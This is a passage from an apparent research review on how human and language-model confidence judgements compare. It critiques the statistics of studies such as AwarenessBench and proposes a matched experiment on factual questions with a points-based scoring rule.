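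Instructions and incentives affect how cautious a subject should be. Steyvers and Peters note that people who appear overconfident may be using the best strategy for the rewards on offer. A tester can apply the same scoring rule for right and wrong judgements to people and models, and pay the people according to their points. The model receives no money, but the points still determine how certain it should be before it answers "sure".

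The number of trials matters because small samples add noise and bias some measures, including ECE. Access to earlier answers is harder to equalise. A person who has just answered a question remembers the answer, some of the reasoning and how difficult it felt. A model in a new conversation has none of this, while a model in the same conversation may have access to every word. The closest match is to ask both for a judgement straight after they answer, keeping the model in the same conversation.

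### Why many runs of one model are not a population

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* compares people and chatbots directly in five studies. In the first, 502 people predicted the results of American football games over ten weeks, with about 50 new participants each week. ChatGPT-3.5 and Google Bard also made predictions once a week. Both the people and the chatbots rated their confidence in each prediction from 50 to 100 percent, then estimated how many they had got right. People earned 1 cent for each correct prediction and 10 cents for an accurate estimate.

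| | Predictions that were right | Estimated share right | Average error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60.6% | 58.7% | 15.7 points |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 67.1% | 9.4 points |
| Bard | 56.7% | 65.7% | 11.2 points |

ChatGPT's estimates were significantly more accurate than people's. With about 14 games a week, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would be off by about 10 points on average through luck, so ChatGPT did about as well as anyone could. But it did so by giving nearly the same estimate every week, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 17.0 for people. A forecaster who always expects to get two thirds right can score extremely well without knowing which predictions are doubtful.

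The ChatGPT figures come from nine weekly runs of one system, whereas the 502 people differed in knowledge and caution. More runs would make the estimate for that system more precise but would not show how other models perform. If a tester ran one model 500 times and treated the runs as 500 participants, even a trivial difference from people could be statistically significant. It is better to treat the model as one subject and report where its score falls among the people's scores. For a claim about models in general, four models count as four subjects, however many replies each one gives.

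Asking a model to play different people doesn't solve the problem. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) had three models answer as experts, as laypeople, and as people of different races, genders and ages. The models' confidence changed in line with stereotypes, while their accuracy stayed the same. A hundred such personas would show what the model associates with different kinds of people, not how those people judge their own answers.

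### Likenesses and differences in confidence

The later studies in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* used a drawing game, factual questions and predictions of other events. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, both people and chatbots tended to overestimate how well they would do, but only people adjusted their estimates afterwards. Someone who predicted 18 right answers and got 15 would typically lower their estimate to about 16. The chatbots were the free versions available at the time, so current models may adjust better.

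Sensitivity varied between chatbots. An early poster for *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* reports gamma correlations between confidence and accuracy, which are 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when right answers always get higher confidence than wrong ones. On one task, ChatGPT scored 0.61, while Gemini and people both scored 0.17. Such results can depend on a few questions, and Liu and colleagues warn in their survey that experiments in which commercial models showed better sensitivity than people tended to use fewer than 50 examples.

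Steyvers and Peters find several other similarities. Models and people assign similar probabilities to words such as "likely". Researchers can estimate a model's confidence from how consistently it gives the same answer, and one theory of human confidence holds that people feel sure when the candidate answers that come to mind agree. Steyvers and Peters also conclude that people and models can reach similar sensitivity, but they caution that the study behind this conclusion used AUROC without matching accuracy.

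Feedback can improve people's calibration, but Steyvers and Peters report no evidence that it improves their sensitivity. Further training can improve both in models, but the gains don't carry over from one kind of judgement to another. A model that has learned to rate its confidence in single answers does not get better at choosing which of two questions it is more likely to answer correctly. If people rated single answers and models chose between pairs, the difference in tasks alone could make their scores differ.

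Steyvers and Peters also suggest that models may not form a separate assessment of their own answers unless asked. The experiments on Gemma's stated confidence are evidence against this for at least one model, because a representation of confidence appeared before the request for a rating.

### The human comparison in AwarenessBench

*AwarenessBench* covers 15 abilities in four areas: metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. The overall score gives each area equal weight. The researchers tested 18 models on 14,381 items and gave a subset of 153 questions to 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 engineers. Participants had up to five hours, worked in their own time and received a flat $70. The instructions prohibited search engines and chatbots.

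| On the questions used with people | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Best model | 66.8 |
| Engineers, average | 66.7 |
| PhD students, average | 65.8 |
| High-school students, average | 62.7 |
| Median model | 57.9 |
| Lowest model | 42.3 |

The researchers conclude that the best models have reached human level overall, but that most are still well behind people in metacognition and self-awareness. The lowest-scoring human group scored 18.1 percent above the median model in metacognition and 50.6 percent above it in self-awareness. The median model scored 26.9 percent above the best human group in social awareness and 8.7 percent above it in situational awareness. Yet the researchers report that the median model beat people on only one ability, which belongs to situational awareness, and this is hard to reconcile with its large lead in social awareness.

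The comparison at the top sets the best of 18 models against the average of each human group. The best of 18 equally good subjects would be expected to score about 1.8 standard deviations above their average by chance alone. The researchers list each model's score on both the shared questions and the full versions of the same tasks, which gives an idea of how large chance differences are here. The gap between the two scores varied across models with a standard deviation of about 4 points, so the best of 18 equally good models would be expected to score about 7 points above their average by chance.

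The 18 models differ in ability, so luck explains only part of the differences in their scores. The same figures suggest that luck still added 2 or 3 points to the top model's score, far more than its 0.1-point lead over the engineers. It would be fairer to compare the average model with the average person, or the best model with the best person.

#### Where the gap in self-awareness comes from

People took only one of the four self-awareness tests. The researchers left out two that did not suit people. In another, the subject must recognise its own writing. All three people in a pilot got everything right, so the researchers assigned every human group a score of 100 percent without testing them. Suppose a model scores 50 on both remaining tests, and people score 50 on the one they took. The model averages 50 and the people average 75, which is 50 percent higher, although they did equally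 well on the only test that both took. The reported gap of 50.6 percent could therefore come almost entirely from the assigned score.

The test that people did take has 15 expert-level questions. Subjects answer each question and separately say whether they could solve it. The score is the raw percentage of questions on which this judgment matches whether the answer was correct, so a person who guesses, gets a quarter of the answers right and always says "no" would score 75 percent.

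#### Where the gap in metacognition comes from

The metacognition score combines three tests. In the first, the subject solves a puzzle and lists the conditions it used. The second measures calibration on 15 questions, and the third is a questionnaire with 18 statements about how reflective the subject is.

The calibration score is 100 minus the expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points, calculated with ten confidence groups. Fifteen answers are too few to measure this reliably. If a perfectly calibrated person gives three answers at each of five confidence levels (10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent), chance alone will lower their expected score to about 81. Someone who always gives 50 percent confidence and gets half the answers right in the long run would score about 90. People therefore lose points for varying their confidence, even when they vary it correctly. The researchers sampled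 each question five times from the models, which may have reduced this penalty for the models.

The questionnaire asks subjects to rate from 1 to 5 how often statements apply to them, for example that they deal with problems by recognising and accepting their own limitations. Higher ratings count as better metacognition. People answer from memories of their lives, though someone with an inflated view of themselves will also score well. A model has no such memories, and its ratings may reflect what training has taught it to say about itself. The researchers also told the models that the study was about the self-awareness of language models, but asked people to give their true feelings and not to imagine what answers the researchers expected. Even with identical instructions, the questionnaire would not check either group's ratings against their behaviour.

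The median model scored about 55 in metacognition on the shared questions, so the 18.1 percent gap is about 10 points. Because the questionnaire makes up a third of the score, the whole gap could come from people rating themselves 1 to 1.5 steps higher than the models rated themselves.

#### Whether people vary less than models

The researchers also conclude that people perform much more consistently than models. Across abilities, the average range was 9.44 points for people and 45.27 for models. But the human figure is the range of three group averages, while the model figure is the range of 18 individual models. Averaging 12 people removes most of their individual differences. If people varied as much as models, the model range should be about 7.4 times the human range. It was only 4.8 times as large, so these figures are not evidence that people vary less. However, differences between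 the three groups may have widened the human range.

Screening participants may also have affected the scores. The researchers removed and replaced five people who answered too fast or whose results looked abnormal, in some cases after comparing those results with random guessing. On questions this hard, an honest participant can score at chance level. The researchers did not remove any model for a low score. Checks on speed would also not catch a participant who consulted a chatbot.

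### Do models know how they make decisions?

According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, Cash and Oppenheimer found that GPT-5 could describe its decision processes about as well as people can, while GPT-4o could not. In the primary study, *Worth the Weight*, 436 people and several models took part in two experiments. They chose between homes that differed on six attributes, then reported in two formats how much weight they had given each attribute.

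The researchers compared these reports with the weights implied by the choices. For example, someone who nearly always picks the larger home must give size a high weight. In the first experiment, GPT-4o's reports matched its choices significantly less well than people's reports matched theirs. In the second, the reports of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were at least as accurate as people's, so the improvement wasn't specific to GPT-5.

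These reports describe how the subject made its own choices, not whether those choices were correct, so a model could do well on this test without doing well on a test of confidence.

More consistent choices could explain part of the models' success. Suppose a person and a model each report weights that correlate 0.8 with their true weights. If the person's choices are erratic, the weights estimated from them might correlate only 0.7 with the true weights, compared with 0.95 for the model. The correlation between reported and estimated weights would then be 0.56 for the person and 0.76 for the model, even though their reports are equally accurate. A tester can check for this by estimating each subject's weights separately from two halves of the choices and seeing how well the estimates agree.

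A model whose choices follow common preferences could also report its weights accurately by giving the weights that most people would give. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) rules this out for a different task. Researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices using randomly generated weights, then asked for the weights in a new conversation. The models could report them, even though they couldn't guess them from common preferences or reread their choices. GPT-4o can evidently report some weights it learned through training, although it did worse than people in the experiment with homes.

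### What the human third-order results can be used for

The existing human results at third order come from judgements about simple images, made by 12 observers in Recht and colleagues' study and 36 in Zheng and colleagues' study. The studies are useful examples of method, and they show that a finer confidence scale can produce what looks like third-order judgement. They don't provide a human baseline for models on text questions.

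Recht and colleagues could compare each person with an ideal observer that had the same eyesight. Nobody can do this for a trivia question, such as one about the Treaty of Tordesillas, because there is no comparable measure of the evidence in a person's memory. A person can also keep thinking about a written question after answering it. If a model had a higher third-order AUROC on trivia than people had on images, the difference could come from the task. Twelve observers are also too few to represent people in general.

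### A matched study on text questions

The study below compares people with four models chosen in advance. It uses short factual questions, such as the year of an event, sorted by difficulty. Each difficulty level has a fixed set of questions, so the tester can also check whether a person's confidence predicts their errors better than other people's results do.

1. Recruit 120 adults with varied levels of education, since the volunteers for the Metacognitive Probe were nearly all graduates. Supervise them so that they can't consult a chatbot.
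2. Give every person and model the same 50 questions, ranging from very easy to very hard. These provide the first-order comparison and show which level each person is likely to get about half right. Pilot the models on harder questions to find their level.
3. Give each person 400 new questions at their level, spread over three sessions of about an hour. Give each model 6,000 at its own level. Check that accuracy is between 40 and 60 percent.
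4. On a random half of the questions, ask whether the answer is right or wrong, then whether the subject is sure of that judgement. As in the earlier protocol for models, "sure" requires at least an 80 percent chance.
5. On the other half, ask for one rating on that protocol's four-point scale, where each rating corresponds to one pair of replies in step 4.
6. Ask for these judgements immediately after each answer. Start a new conversation with the model for every question, and give nobody feedback. Let the model reason before answering, but turn reasoning off for the judgements if possible, and give people only a few seconds for each one.

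Everyone gets the same rules for points. A correct answer earns 10 points, and a correct judgement of that answer earns 1. "Sure" earns another point if the judgement is correct and costs 4 if it is not, while "unsure" earns nothing. If the judgement has a probability p of being correct, the expected value of "sure" is:

> p − 4 × (1 − p) = 5p − 4

This is above zero only when p is above 80 percent, so the payment matches the instructions. Each rating on the four-point scale earns the same as the corresponding pair of replies. The 10 points for a correct answer are necessary because participants could otherwise write nonsense and be sure it was wrong.

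| Order | Measure | Smallest difference from people that the study would probably detect |
|---|---|---|
| First | Share of the 50 common questions answered correctly | About 20 points |
| Second | AUROC of the four-point ratings | 0.035 |
| Third | Third-order AUROC from the two replies, minus the one calculated from the four-point ratings | 0.05 |

"Probably" here means 80 percent of the time, after allowing for four comparisons. The third-order figure assumes hit and false-alarm rates like those of model A in the earlier example. The calculations also assume that people's true scores have standard deviations of 0.05 at second order and 0.03 at third order. A pilot study with people should check these assumptions.

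The tester compares each model separately with the average person on the second and third orders. A difference counts if it is at least 0.05 and its confidence interval, adjusted for the four comparisons, excludes zero. If the whole interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05, the model and the average person are practically the same on that measure. Any other result is undecided. The tester should also show the spread of individual scores, because a model above the human average may still score lower than many people.

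The third-order measure could well be close to zero for both people and models, given what Zheng and colleagues found. In that case the two would be alike only in showing no sign of a separate third-order ability. A clear gain in people but not in a model would be evidence of a human advantage.

If a model showed a gain and people didn't, the model would also need to take the earlier protocol's two further checks, the repeated judgement and the reversed one. People can't take either check in the same form because they would remember their earlier answers.
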